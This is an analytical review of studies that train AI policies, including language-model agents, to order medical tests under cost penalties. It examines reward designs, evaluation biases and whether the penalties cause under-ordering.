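Cheng and colleagues estimate a separate future total for each of the four parts instead of adding them together with a penalty weight. They discard any action that another action beats on all four. The policy then orders a test only if ordering is better than not ordering on every part, including cost. Since a test always adds a cost, this rule would block most orders, so they allow some slack on cost. They adjust the slack until the total number of recommended orders roughly matches the number of doctors' orders in the training records.

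This choice limits what the study can show about under-ordering. The study effectively fixed the number of tests in advance, and training determined only when to do them and for whom. The policy could still under-order for some patients by giving their tests to others, but the experiment does not show what happens when a cost penalty is too large. As a safeguard, the system also orders a test if the policy recommends none for 24 hours.

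Despite this matching, the paper reports large reductions. In the held-out records, the policy recommended 12,358 white cell counts where doctors had ordered 22,172, a drop of 44%. For lactate the drop was 27%. Much of the reduction probably comes from how the authors counted. When the policy recommended a test several times in a row with no doctor's order in between, they counted only the first recommendation, because the policy never received the result of the test it had just recommended and so could keep recommending it. But the first result might have been abnormal and justified a second test. The 44% is therefore an estimate of the reduction on a ward, and it assumes that one result would have been enough.

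The recommended tests were about twice as informative as the doctors' tests, judging by the gap between the forecast and a later reconstruction of the true value. They also came earlier, based on the first order in the 48 hours before each treatment. For white cell counts, the policy's order came 13.2 hours before treatment on average, and the doctors' order came 9.1 hours before. For lactate, the figures were 15.9 and 14.4 hours.

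This is limited evidence against the worry that a cost penalty delays the detection of deterioration, at least when the total number of tests stays near normal. The policy was rewarded for information and for tests that preceded treatment, so it was likely to do well on both measures. An earlier test also does not guarantee earlier treatment, and the comparison leaves out patients who deteriorated but were not treated.

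### Choosing test panels for three diagnoses

Besides the ferritin task, Yu and colleagues trained policies on 23,950 intensive care visits to predict acute kidney injury and on 5,783 patients with sepsis to predict death in hospital. Kidney injury occurred in 16.5% of the visits, and 14.5% of the sepsis patients died.

With outcomes this uncommon, a policy can be accurate without testing anyone, so the authors maximise the F1 score:

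$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FN)}$$

TP is the share of all patients whom the policy correctly calls positive, FP is the share it wrongly calls positive, and FN is the share it wrongly calls negative. The F1 formula divides one total by another, so it cannot be written as a sum of fixed rewards per patient, and standard reinforcement learning cannot maximise it directly. The researchers therefore trained policies with 190 combinations of two weights, one for finding a true case and one for cost. They plotted each policy's F1 score against its cost and took the upper edge of the points as the frontier, from which a hospital could choose the best policy for its budget.

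They drew this edge using the same test patients on whom they report the results, which makes it somewhat optimistic. Taking the best of many noisy scores favours policies that scored well by chance, and the sepsis test set has only 579 patients, of whom about 84 died.

For each task, the table compares one learned policy with the best conventional model that uses all panels and the best one that uses only two fixed panels, the complete blood count and the comprehensive metabolic panel.

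| Task | All panels | Two fixed panels | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ferritin | F1 0.627, $290 | F1 0.571, $92 | F1 0.624, $62 |
| Kidney injury | F1 0.494, $591 | F1 0.491, $92 | F1 0.495, $97 |
| Death from sepsis | F1 0.517, $591 | F1 0.502, $92 | F1 0.562, $90 |

The learned policies cost 79–85% less than full testing and score about as well on all three tasks. Some scored higher, but in repeated runs the differences in F1 from full testing were smaller than the policies' standard deviations, so they may not be real improvements.

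The savings in the kidney and sepsis tasks are less impressive than they first appear, because omitting one panel would achieve most of them. The arterial blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591 total, so ordering everything else for every patient would cost $118 and save 80%. For kidney injury, the two fixed panels also do as well as the learned policy for $5 less. The ferritin baseline includes the cost of some results twice, since the basic panels repeat values in the complete ones. At the listed prices, four panels costing $198 cover all 39 tests, and the saving against that figure is 69%. For ferritin, the learned policy does look clearly better than the two fixed panels.

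Dropping the blood gas panel may be right for predicting kidney injury, but patients need it for other reasons. About half the patients in the kidney data were on mechanical ventilation, and doctors use blood gases to adjust the ventilator. A reward based on one diagnosis treats any test that serves another purpose as waste. (In the kidney data, the panel contributes only the lowest and highest oxygen saturation, which a clip on the finger normally measures for far less than $473.)

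The F1 score also sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed case. At an F1 of 0.5, the number is about three. A policy with that score misses half of the cases if its precision and recall are equal. Full testing scores no better on kidney injury, so skipped tests are not the main reason for the misses. But at an F1 of 0.5, a policy that maximises F1 would accept one more missed death to avoid four false alarms, a trade that a hospital might reject.

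Yu and colleagues report that their policy recommends creatinine as an important predictor for 95% of patients in the kidney task. This is reassuring because doctors use creatinine to diagnose kidney injury. The other 5% would be about 120 of the 2,386 test patients, and these are the ones to examine for under-ordering. A problem in so small a group is unlikely to show in overall scores.

One comparison method, an earlier reinforcement learning system, failed in a different way. It used the same network to choose tests and make the diagnosis, and it scored an F1 of 0.112 on sepsis while spending $301 per patient. The authors suspect that sharing the network made training unstable when positive cases were rare. Evidently, a policy trained with a cost penalty can still be expensive if it fails to learn.

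### Blood-test orders with clinical rules in the reward

Ji, Amaral and colleagues (2025), in *ExOSITO*, object to the rewards in earlier work on intensive care. Some of it rewarded policies for lowering predicted mortality, but a blood test only informs a doctor, who then decides what to do, and a model that leaves out the doctor wrongly attributes the outcome to the test. They also criticize earlier methods for giving every test the same cost and for learning from records in which doctors habitually over-order. Their complaint that such systems aim to replace clinicians seems unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who proposed keeping a clinician in the loop.

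Their own policy chooses among ten routine blood tests once a day. A forecasting model uses the last 48 hours of a patient's data to predict the next 24, and doctors can see these forecasts alongside the recommended tests. They trained it on 57,212 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and separately on 32,216 stays from a Swiss hospital.

What sets the method apart is a list of clinical rules for when a test is required. For example, a haemoglobin level below 7 calls for a complete blood count. During training, the authors sort the tests for each patient into three groups:

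- Tests that a rule requires. The policy loses reward for leaving these out.
- Tests that no rule requires and the doctor did not order. The policy loses reward for ordering these.
- Tests that the doctor ordered without a rule requiring them. Here the policy is free to choose, and the reward depends on cost and on how much the forecast differs from recent values.

The full reward is

$$g = \Delta X - \beta_1 L_b - \beta_2 C$$

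where ΔX is the expected change in the ordered values, L_b counts departures from the first two groups, C is the relative cost and the two β weights set the balance. The rules can look at the patient's actual next day during training, which the deployed policy has to forecast. A further constraint, which the authors call overlap, keeps the policy to combinations of tests that doctors might plausibly have ordered for similar patients.

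The results for the Boston data are below. A score of zero for missed tests means that a policy ordered everything the rules required.

| Policy | Relative cost | Required tests missed | Tests that neither rules nor doctors called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Learned, without the overlap constraint | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Learned, with the overlap constraint | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

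With the constraint, the policy costs almost the same as the doctors' orders and misses roughly half as many required tests. In the Swiss data, the score for missed tests fell from 0.98 to 0.50 and cost fell from 0.55 to 0.52. This is the most encouraging result in the three studies because omissions were measured against a standard that does not come from the doctors' orders. However, the score of 0.67 does not support the abstract's claim that the policy reduces costs without omitting any vital test.

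The comparison also favours the learned policy, because the authors trained it on the same rules they used to score it. Some of the doctors' apparent misses come from the timing of orders or the end of a stay. The rules are deliberately conservative and apply mainly to extreme values, so a policy could satisfy them all and still skip a test that a patient needed.

The overlap constraint keeps the policy close to what doctors did, where the data are more reliable. But doctors often left out required tests, so adding the constraint nearly doubled the score for missed tests, from 0.34 to 0.67. Loosening it would bring back some of those tests, along with many that nobody had called for.

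Ji and colleagues also tested an earlier reinforcement learning method by Chang, Mai and Goldenberg, which learns from predicted mortality. Its low-cost version was cheaper than the doctors in the Boston data (0.62 against 0.67) but departed further from the rules and orders combined (1.8 against 1.24). The same was true in the Swiss data. The comparison can't establish that the savings caused omissions, even though the results look like what one would expect from a policy that saves money by skipping required tests. It combines missed tests with superfluous ones, and the method's high-cost version departed even further.

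### Estimating a policy's results from doctors' decisions

None of these policies ordered a test for a real patient. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from past records how well a policy would have performed. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. At each decision, it multiplies the patient's weight by the probability that the policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that doctors take it in similar patients. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the weight doubles. If the policy would never take the action, the weight drops to zero.

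By this method, Cheng and colleagues' policy scored better than the doctors on all four parts of the reward for all four tests. Its advantage over policies that ordered tests at random was less consistent, especially for lactate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that lactate orders were too sparse for precise estimates.

The multiplication makes the estimate fragile when decisions are frequent. If a deterministic policy makes hourly decisions for three days and agrees with the doctor 95% of the time, independently at each hour, it agrees on all 72 decisions for only 2.5% of patients, or about 60 of the 2,424 in the test set. At 90% agreement, it does so for about one patient. Cheng and colleagues use a version that weights each step by the decisions up to that point, so estimates for the early hours of a stay draw on more patients, but those for the later hours still depend on very few.

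Under-ordering adds a bias besides the shortage of data. A policy that tests rarely will agree with doctors mostly about patients whom doctors also tested rarely, and many of those patients were doing well. The method can correct for this if the record contains everything the doctor knew. But a doctor may have skipped a test because the patient was sitting up and talking, which the database may not include. The estimate will then make skipping tests look safer than it is, because doctors had chosen the patients for whom it was safe. Ji and colleagues assume that no such hidden factors exist, but concede that some are inevitable in intensive care.

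They decided against off-policy evaluation because their data contain no true measure of how useful a test was to the doctor, and doctors' past orders do not cover the full range of combinations that a new policy might choose. Instead, they report scores on their own reward and its parts. This avoids unstable weights, but the scores will miss any harm that the reward leaves out.

### Tests without a recorded result

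Hospital records contain results only for tests that were done. If a doctor ordered a test that the policy would have skipped, researchers can look up what the policy would have missed, but they can't do this if the doctor skipped the test too. Records can therefore help show that a policy orders too little compared with doctors, but they are much less useful for finding omissions that the policy has learned from doctors. Such omissions may be common, given how many indicated tests doctors failed to order in the audits pooled by Zhi and colleagues. The reward used by Ji and colleagues even discourages the policy from correcting these omissions unless a rule covers them.

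Missing results also distort how useful a test appears. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, mainly to study when a diagnostic program should stop testing. The program can request 12 types of test. If the record has no result for a requested test, the program receives a message saying so, and the charge for the test still applies. Among the evaluation patients, 97.5% had a recorded blood count, but only 13.4% had a CT result and 12.3% an ultrasound. The results come from discharge notes, so a missing one may mean that nobody did the test or that the note left it out.

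A CT scan costs 12 units in this benchmark, but a result is available for only 13.4% of patients, so each actual result costs about 90 units on average. A policy trained on these records with a cost penalty would be charged the full price of every scan but would usually get no result. It might therefore learn to skip scans that would be worth ordering in a hospital, where a scan produces a result. The effect is smaller if the patients without a recorded scan needed it less, but the records don't show how many of them did.

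In the same benchmark, more testing eventually made diagnoses worse. The program was wrong about 28.3% of patients from the initial history and presentation alone, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after all twelve. At each step, more than 60% of the new requests returned no result. Wu and Rus attribute these numbers to this particular program and dataset and do not conclude that testing is harmful, although the numbers taken at face value favour a policy that stops almost immediately.

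Which results are missing from a record can also reveal what the doctor suspected. An ultrasound in the record may mean that a doctor suspected gallstones, whatever the scan showed. Wu and Rus measured this by predicting the diagnosis using only which results were present, and they report an AUROC of 0.597. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A policy could use this clue in old records to diagnose patients with fewer tests, but would lose it in a clinic, where a result exists because the policy ordered the test. The effect is probably modest in this dataset, since the pattern of recorded tests was only weakly informative.

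### Harm to patients

None of these four studies measured harm to patients from skipped tests. Cheng and colleagues call the risk of changing test orders low and consider this a reason to try such systems with a clinician in the loop, but they did not measure that risk. Wu and Rus came closest by counting wrong automatic diagnoses in patients who had one of several diseases, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. They note that no clinician judged whether those errors caused harm or how urgent the cases were.

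Better outcome data would only partly solve this, because the patients in the records received the tests their doctors ordered, not the ones the policy would have chosen. If a patient recovered after a lactate test that the policy would have skipped, the record cannot show whether the patient would have recovered without it. Ji and colleagues plan a silent trial, in which the policy would make recommendations in a working intensive care unit without affecting care. Researchers could count the required tests that the policy would omit for current patients, and doctors could judge whether those omissions were dangerous. The trial still could not measure the harm from omitting those tests, because doctors would still order them.

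## Training experiments that add, remove or vary the cost penalty

The studies on hospital records mostly compared penalised policies with doctors or with full testing, so they can't separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the system. Three experiments come closer to doing so because researchers trained the same system with and without the penalty, or at several penalty strengths. At ordinary strengths, the penalty cut costs and barely changed average accuracy. The clearest sign of a problem comes from a run in which researchers deliberately set the cost of one useful test too high.

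### LA-CDM with and without test prices

In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a system called LA-CDM on the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. All 2,400 patients in the dataset had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis. The researchers trained on 80% of them and kept 10%, about 240 patients, for the final test.

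LA-CDM consists of two agents, which are the same language model (Qwen-2.5-7B) working under different instructions. The hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and states its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads that hypothesis along with the patient's information, and either orders one test or commits to a diagnosis. Training rotates between choosing actions, naming the right disease and stating an accurate confidence. The cost penalty applies only to choosing actions, where the reward is

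$$R = R_{\text{diag}} - \sum_{t} c(t)$$

R_diag is a fixed positive number for a correct diagnosis and a fixed negative number for a wrong one, and c(t) is the scaled price of each test. The prices come from the hospital's list, on which a CT scan costs $1,306, an ultrasound $1,288 and a complete blood count $71. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scaled them so that the total penalty for ordering every test would equal the reward for one correct diagnosis. The listed prices add up to $9,890, so ordering a CT scan subtracts about 13% of that reward and ordering a blood count subtracts 0.7%.

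Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that ordering more tests is always worthwhile if it helps to reach the correct diagnosis. That is true when a test turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one, but the policy has to decide whether to order the test before it knows whether this will happen. If a wrong diagnosis scored zero, a CT scan would be worth ordering only when it raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 13 percentage points. A negative score for wrong diagnoses lowers this threshold, to 6.6 points if the loss is as large as the gain from a correct diagnosis. A scan to rule out a 3% risk would not be worth ordering under either scoring scheme.

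The table compares training without the cost reward, training with it, and a third run in which the researchers changed each price by about 7% or less to imitate another hospital's prices. Micro F1 pools all patients, so here it is close to the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

| Training | Mean accuracy over the four diseases (%) | Diverticulitis accuracy (%) | Micro F1 (%) | Average test cost |
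|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost reward | 82.3 | 82.1 | 84.3 | $1,428 |
| Cost reward | 81.3 | 75.0 | 84.1 | $1,296 |
| Cost reward, slightly different prices | 82.3 | 83.6 | 83.9 | $1,276 |

The cost reward cut spending by 9%, and mean accuracy fell by one point. Accuracy for diverticulitis fell by seven points, probably by chance. Appendicitis is the most common of the four diseases, so seven points in another disease amount to only a few of the 240 patients. With the slightly different prices, accuracy for diverticulitis recovered completely, while accuracy for cholecystitis fell from 83.6% to 75.0%. Such small price changes can hardly explain large swings in opposite directions.

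LA-CDM misses some diagnoses that more information might have caught. The same language model, fine-tuned on complete records, reached a mean accuracy of 92.8% at $3,793 per patient. LA-CDM scored about ten points lower even without the cost reward, so test prices can't be the main reason for the gap. Part of it may arise because the comparison model was trained only on diagnosis. Overconfidence may explain some of the rest. In one failure that the paper describes, LA-CDM became very sure of a wrong diagnosis too early in a patient with cholecystitis. Such overconfidence can end testing too soon even when tests are free.

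When the trained policy suspected cholecystitis, it most often chose an ultrasound (64.9% of cases), and when it suspected appendicitis, it most often chose a CT scan (85.1%). Both choices are in line with guidelines, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the paper does not give these figures for the version without the cost reward, so it does not show directly whether the penalty displaced a recommended test.

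### A blood test priced out of use

To check that the policy responds to test costs, Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained it with a penalty of 10 for each complete blood count and between 0 and 1 for every other test. The policy then ordered the count in 2.5% of cases, down from 19.2%. Micro F1 fell from 84.1% to 81.9%, and the average F1 over the four diseases from 81.3% to 77.8%.

This drop is larger than the variation among the three runs at ordinary prices, which had micro F1 scores between 83.9% and 84.3%, although three runs are few for a comparison. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing information from the blood count, which is useful in many situations. If they are right, this is a small, artificial case of the failure that the skipping rule predicts, in which the policy stops ordering an overpriced test and its diagnoses get worse.

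The drop in F1 may reflect a weaker training signal for correctness as well as the missing blood count results. LA-CDM trains with GRPO, which scores each run relative to its group. Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, a blood count subtracts 10, and other tests carry no penalty. In a group of four, two runs are correct without a blood count, one is wrong without it, and one is correct with it and so scores −9. The advantages are then +0.73, +0.73, +0.24 and −1.70, so training reinforces the wrong run because it avoided the blood count. Withholding blood counts from the ordinary policy would help to separate the two effects.

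### How CDPR prices a single step

LA-CDM's reward scores a whole run. CDPR also scores single actions against their alternatives, which Peng and colleagues call a counterfactual reward. They trained a smaller language model, Qwen3-4B, on 23,377 cases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that LA-CDM also used.

At each step, the method samples the policy's next action eight times. If the answers disagree enough, it takes up to four of the most common ones and plays out each of them four times. It then scores each continuation by its utility:

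$$U = \mathbf{1}(\hat{d} = d^{*}) - 0.05\,N_{\text{tests}} - 0.02\,C - 0.10\,N_{\text{na}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. N_tests is the number of tests, C is their total price and N_na is the number of requests for tests with no result in the record. The process reward for an action is its average utility minus the average over all the candidates:

$$R_{\text{proc}}(a) = \hat{U}(a) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a'} \hat{U}(a')$$

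where M is the number of candidates. The training score for a run is 1 for a correct final diagnosis, with no deduction for tests, plus half the sum of its process rewards.

In one sample case from the paper, a woman with pain in the lower right abdomen has a CT scan, listed at $29.73, that shows appendicitis. If prices enter the formula in dollars, as the definition suggests, the scan's penalty is 0.05 + 0.02 × 29.73 = 0.64. Suppose the policy would diagnose her correctly in two of four continuations if it stopped now, and in all four after a scan. Stopping then has a utility of 0.50 and scanning 0.36, so the process reward favours stopping. The total score still favours the scan, because scanning raises the expected reward for correctness by 0.5 and lowers the process reward by only 0.07.

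By the same calculation, ordering a CT scan increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than about 21 percentage points. This threshold is higher than LA-CDM's, even though the listed price is 44 times lower because CDPR uses Medicare fee schedules and LA-CDM uses the hospital's standard charges. Listed prices are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a reward discourages a test unless the weight on them is also known.

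Two features of the method could lead it to undervalue tests. First, according to the paper's appendix, it generates new continuations with a frozen copy of the untrained model. If that model can't interpret a result, the test appears to have little value, even though the trained policy might use it well. The method reduces this problem by reusing runs from the current policy when it has enough of them. Second, it generally leaves a step alone when the policy is confident, so it may not correct a policy that has become confident about stopping too early.

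### Removing CDPR's charges one at a time

Peng and colleagues retrained the system without each part of the reward and tested every version on 750 Boston patients.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average number of tests | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CDPR | 53.07 | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| No charge for price | 52.10 | 2.20 | $79.20 |
| No charge per test | 51.85 | 4.10 | $78.40 |
| No charge for unavailable tests | 50.62 | 4.85 | $62.50 |
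| No process reward at all | 47.33 | 2.55 | $52.30 |

Removing the cost penalty more than doubled the average cost and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. If the penalty had often made the policy skip tests that patients needed for a diagnosis, removing it should have raised accuracy, so this result is evidence against harm on average. It is not strong evidence that the penalty improves diagnosis, because one point is about 7 of the 750 patients and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

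The policy ordered almost the same number of tests without the price charge, so that charge seems to work mostly by replacing expensive tests with cheaper ones. When the charge per test was absent, the policy ordered almost twice as many tests.

Oddly, the version without the price penalty spent more than the version with no process reward. A likely explanation is that, without a price penalty, the process reward encourages any test that improves the diagnosis, however expensive. If so, the price penalty partly offsets spending that the rest of the method encourages. No version keeps the process reward for correctness and removes all three penalties, so the experiment can't show their combined effect.

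Every version also received the same written instructions, which tell the model not to over-investigate, so even the version trained only on correctness was under some pressure to limit testing. LA-CDM's instructions instead tell the model to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis.

The penalty for requesting unavailable tests may itself cause under-ordering. Peng and colleagues describe it as a deterrent to clinically infeasible requests, but it applies to any test missing from the patient's record. The policy therefore loses 0.10 for requesting a test that the treating doctor should have ordered but didn't, which is twice the count-based penalty for an ordinary test. Removing the penalty for unavailable tests did not improve accuracy in this experiment, but the missing results remained missing, so accuracy could not reflect the benefit of those tests.

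The researchers also varied the weight of the whole process reward and found the highest accuracy at the default of one half. Varying this weight changes the reward for correctness and both test penalties together, so it doesn't show when either penalty is too large. Physicians rated CDPR's individual choices highly, but they did not compare versions with and without the penalties.

### Few tests at an unfamiliar hospital

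The result that looks most like under-ordering comes from the partner hospital, where CDPR ordered less than a quarter as many tests as DiagAgent-14B and was about four points less accurate. Peng and colleagues think the extra tests helped DiagAgent in complex cases, but they still prefer CDPR's trade-off because its tests cost roughly one-sixteenth as much.

The number of tests alone can't explain this gap, since GPT-5.4 used even fewer tests and was more accurate than both systems. An untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as CDPR, scored 32.88% with two tests. CDPR's small size probably matters at least as much as its test orders.

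The next table compares CDPR with its starting model and with a version of that model trained by GRPO on correctness alone. ClinicalBench is a set of 1,500 cases from Chinese hospitals.

| System | Boston | ClinicalBench | Partner hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.4%, 1.38 tests, $40 | 44.9%, 1.13 tests, $20 | 26.0%, 1.08 tests, $35 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 47.3%, 2.55 tests, $52 | 51.7%, 3.65 tests, $34 | 29.4%, 1.50 tests, $33 |
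| CDPR | 53.1%, 2.10 tests, $37 | 59.1%, 3.02 tests, $17 | 30.1%, 1.24 tests, $17 |

The starting model already ordered only about one test per patient at the partner hospital, and training raised that number, as it did on the other two sets. CDPR ordered fewer tests than the version trained on correctness alone but was slightly more accurate, so there is no sign that its cost penalty lowered accuracy at this hospital.

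CDPR's tests, though, cost only about $13 each at the partner hospital, compared with $33 for the starting model's and $58 for GPT-5.4's. The hospital's patients had conditions such as kidney cysts, kidney stones and lung nodules, which doctors usually find by imaging. A policy that has learned to favour inexpensive blood tests could miss these conditions, but this is a guess, because Peng and colleagues do not break accuracy down by disease or type of test.

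DiagAgent and CDPR also trained in different environments. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) trained DiagAgent in a virtual clinic, where a separate model generates a plausible result for any examination the agent requests. CDPR trained on past records, in which many requests return nothing. An agent that always gets a result might learn to request more tests, which could account for some of DiagAgent's extra tests independently of any cost penalty.

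### ActiveMedAgent and a rising penalty

A comparison of two settings can miss a penalty weight at which testing suddenly drops. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, tried seven values of λ from 0 to 10. In their system, an existing model that reads text and images, such as GPT-4o, does the diagnosing and never changes. A small separate network decides whether to show it another piece of evidence, such as examination findings, laboratory results or an image, or to stop. The objective for each patient is

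$$\frac{1}{\text{rank of the true diagnosis}} - \lambda \sum_{t} \frac{\text{cost}_t}{\text{highest cost}}$$

The policy receives a reward of 1 for ranking the true diagnosis first and 0.5 for ranking it second. The penalty is λ for the most expensive piece of evidence and proportionately less for cheaper ones.

To train the network, Ma and colleagues record runs in which the diagnosing model gathers evidence step by step. They score each step by how much it improved the ranking, minus its cost. The network then learns to copy the recorded steps, with exponentially more weight on higher-scoring steps. This requires fewer calls to the diagnosing model than letting the network try out new strategies.

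The table gives five of the seven settings. The costs correspond to the NEJM Image Challenge, a set of cases for which all the evidence together costs $1,125. The last column, which is derived, gives the smallest average penalty each policy could have incurred under the objective.

| λ | Accuracy (%) | Average cost | Pieces of evidence | Penalty of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | $788 | 3.0 | 0 |
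| 0.5 | 62.1 | $714 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 62.0 | $655 | 2.8 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 61.4 | $415 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 60.9 | $298 | 2.2 | 2.65 |

In the paper's text, λ = 5 cuts cost by 55% and accuracy by 1.4 points, but in its table the reductions are 47% and 1.1 points. Either way, cost falls substantially with very little loss of accuracy, and there is no sudden drop in testing.

The penalties in the last column give reason to doubt that this sweep tests the danger of a large λ. No single piece of evidence can cost more than the total of $1,125, so at λ = 5 the average penalty is at least 1.84, while a perfect diagnosis earns only 1. A policy that ordered nothing would score higher than the trained one, which still requests 2.5 pieces of evidence per patient. The training method is therefore far from maximising its objective at high λ, possibly because it copies recorded steps and never directly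 lowers an action's probability. A method that optimised the objective more fully could skip much more evidence and lose much more accuracy.

At the default λ of 0.5, training actually made premature stopping less common. When GPT-4o decided for itself on the NEJM cases, it stopped early every time, after an average of two pieces of evidence, and was right in 23.2% of cases. The trained network gathered 2.7 pieces on average and raised accuracy to 48.3%, slightly above the 46.7% that GPT-4o reached with all the evidence. (These figures come from a different test setup than the sweep, so the accuracies are not comparable between the two.)

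### Cases in which less evidence gave the right answer

Across three datasets and two diagnosing models, Ma and colleagues counted 175 cases in which the diagnosis was right with selected evidence but wrong with all the available evidence. In one eye case, the network stopped after two pieces of evidence costing $120, and the diagnosis was correct. With all $570 of evidence, including retinal scans, the model ranked the correct diagnosis lower. Ma and colleagues call this information overload and treat it as a weakness of the diagnosing model. They do not advise doctors to gather less evidence.

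Some omissions that improve a policy's accuracy may therefore be mistakes in a clinic. If a scan leads the diagnosing model to a wrong diagnosis, skipping it raises the score even at λ = 0, but a doctor who can read the scan properly might still need it. The same problem could apply to Wu and Rus's study of patients with abdominal pain, in which a program made more errors after requesting all the tests than after requesting one.

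To interpret the 175 cases, one also needs to know how often the full evidence led to the right answer and the selected evidence to a wrong one. Ma and colleagues report this for a stress test of 200 NEJM cases to which they added two irrelevant pieces of evidence. It happened in 18 cases (9%), compared with 42 in which the network was right and the full evidence led to a wrong answer. Those 18 cases are the first place to look for skipped evidence that a patient needed, although some of them may be due to chance.

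These counts need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper compares the network with ten alternatives and reports exactly 140 ties in each comparison, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Its appendix also describes some statistics as still to be generated from the case-level predictions.

Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that a policy could learn to request too little costly evidence in rare or ambiguous cases, which would make it look efficient while delaying a necessary step. Some of the remaining failures they analyzed came from insufficient evidence, and others came from fixating on irrelevant evidence or requesting too many images. The insufficient-evidence errors are compatible with the warning but don't confirm it, since a policy can also stop too early without a cost penalty, as GPT-4o did. If the penalty were responsible, these errors should be more common at λ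 = 10 than at λ = 0, especially in rare diseases.

### Why no policy stopped testing altogether

None of the three experiments produced a policy that ordered no tests. The closest case was LA-CDM, where the policy almost stopped ordering blood counts but still ordered other tests.

These designs make it unlikely that a policy will stop ordering tests altogether. In LA-CDM, the combined penalty for all the tests is no larger than the reward for one correct diagnosis. CDPR does not subtract test costs from the reward for a correct final diagnosis, and applies them only in comparisons at steps where the policy is uncertain. ActiveMedAgent's penalties were large enough to make ordering no tests the better choice, but its training method did not move the policy that far.

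The sharp drop that the arithmetic predicts is therefore still untested in these systems. A direct experiment would use a training method that closely maximises the reward, raise the price of all tests together until the policy stopped ordering any, and record which tests disappeared first. LA-CDM would be convenient for this, since it responded when its developers changed the price of a single test.

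### Average accuracy on past cases

Average accuracy is a reasonable check for omissions that affect many patients. If the penalties in LA-CDM and CDPR had removed tests that most patients needed for a diagnosis, accuracy should have fallen clearly, but it did not. These results are evidence against the idea that any cost penalty leads to widespread missed diagnoses.

Average accuracy is much less useful for rare diseases. Suppose 2% of CDPR's 750 test patients, or 15 people, had a dangerous disease, and the cost penalty made the policy miss all of them. Accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points, well within the margin of error. The reward and the accuracy figure also treat all wrong diagnoses alike, so 15 missed cases of a harmless condition would look the same.

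The choice of patients can completely hide a policy's failure to order a needed test. Everyone in LA-CDM's data has one of four diseases, and the policy's instructions list them. A woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause fatal bleeding. No patient in these data has that diagnosis, so a policy could skip the test every time without losing accuracy.

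Accuracy also doesn't measure the value of tests done for reasons other than diagnosis, such as blood gas tests in ventilated patients. A CT scan in a patient with appendicitis can show whether the appendix has burst, which affects treatment, but a policy that correctly guesses appendicitis without the scan is scored as fully correct.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that LA-CDM, which is trained on past records, can only learn to be more efficient within the testing that doctors carried out.

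CDPR diagnosed about seven more patients correctly with the price charge than without it, but this net figure doesn't show how many diagnoses changed. Seven patients could have gained a correct diagnosis and none lost one, or sixty could have gained one and fifty-three lost one. If the researchers kept the individual runs, they could, without further training, list the patients whose diagnosis changed from right to wrong and check which tests the penalised policy had left out.

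## Simulated consultations: too few tests without a trained cost penalty

Language models can stop ordering tests too early even when they were not trained with a cost penalty, as GPT-4o did in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. Simulated consultations suggest several other causes, such as a limit on turns or training in which the model could not order tests. A low test count in a policy trained with a cost penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it.

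### Published cases as step-by-step consultations

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult teaching cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The model or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order named tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

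A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. At first it answered "not available" if the file lacked the requested result. Nori and colleagues noticed that this answer hinted that the request was misguided and discouraged reasonable lines of investigation, so they had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the case. As a result, a model in SDBench never pays for a test that returns no result, unlike the program in Wu and Rus's benchmark. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged only eight as possibly problematic.

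A round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, and ends when the model orders a test. For each test, a program finds the billing code and looks up what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. Another language model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A grade of four or five counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Accuracy (%) | Average cost |
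|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9 | $4,735 |

The physicians were 21 American and British generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues. Nori and colleagues concede that generalists might refer such patients to specialists, so the 19.9% is weak evidence of whether doctors order enough tests in ordinary practice.

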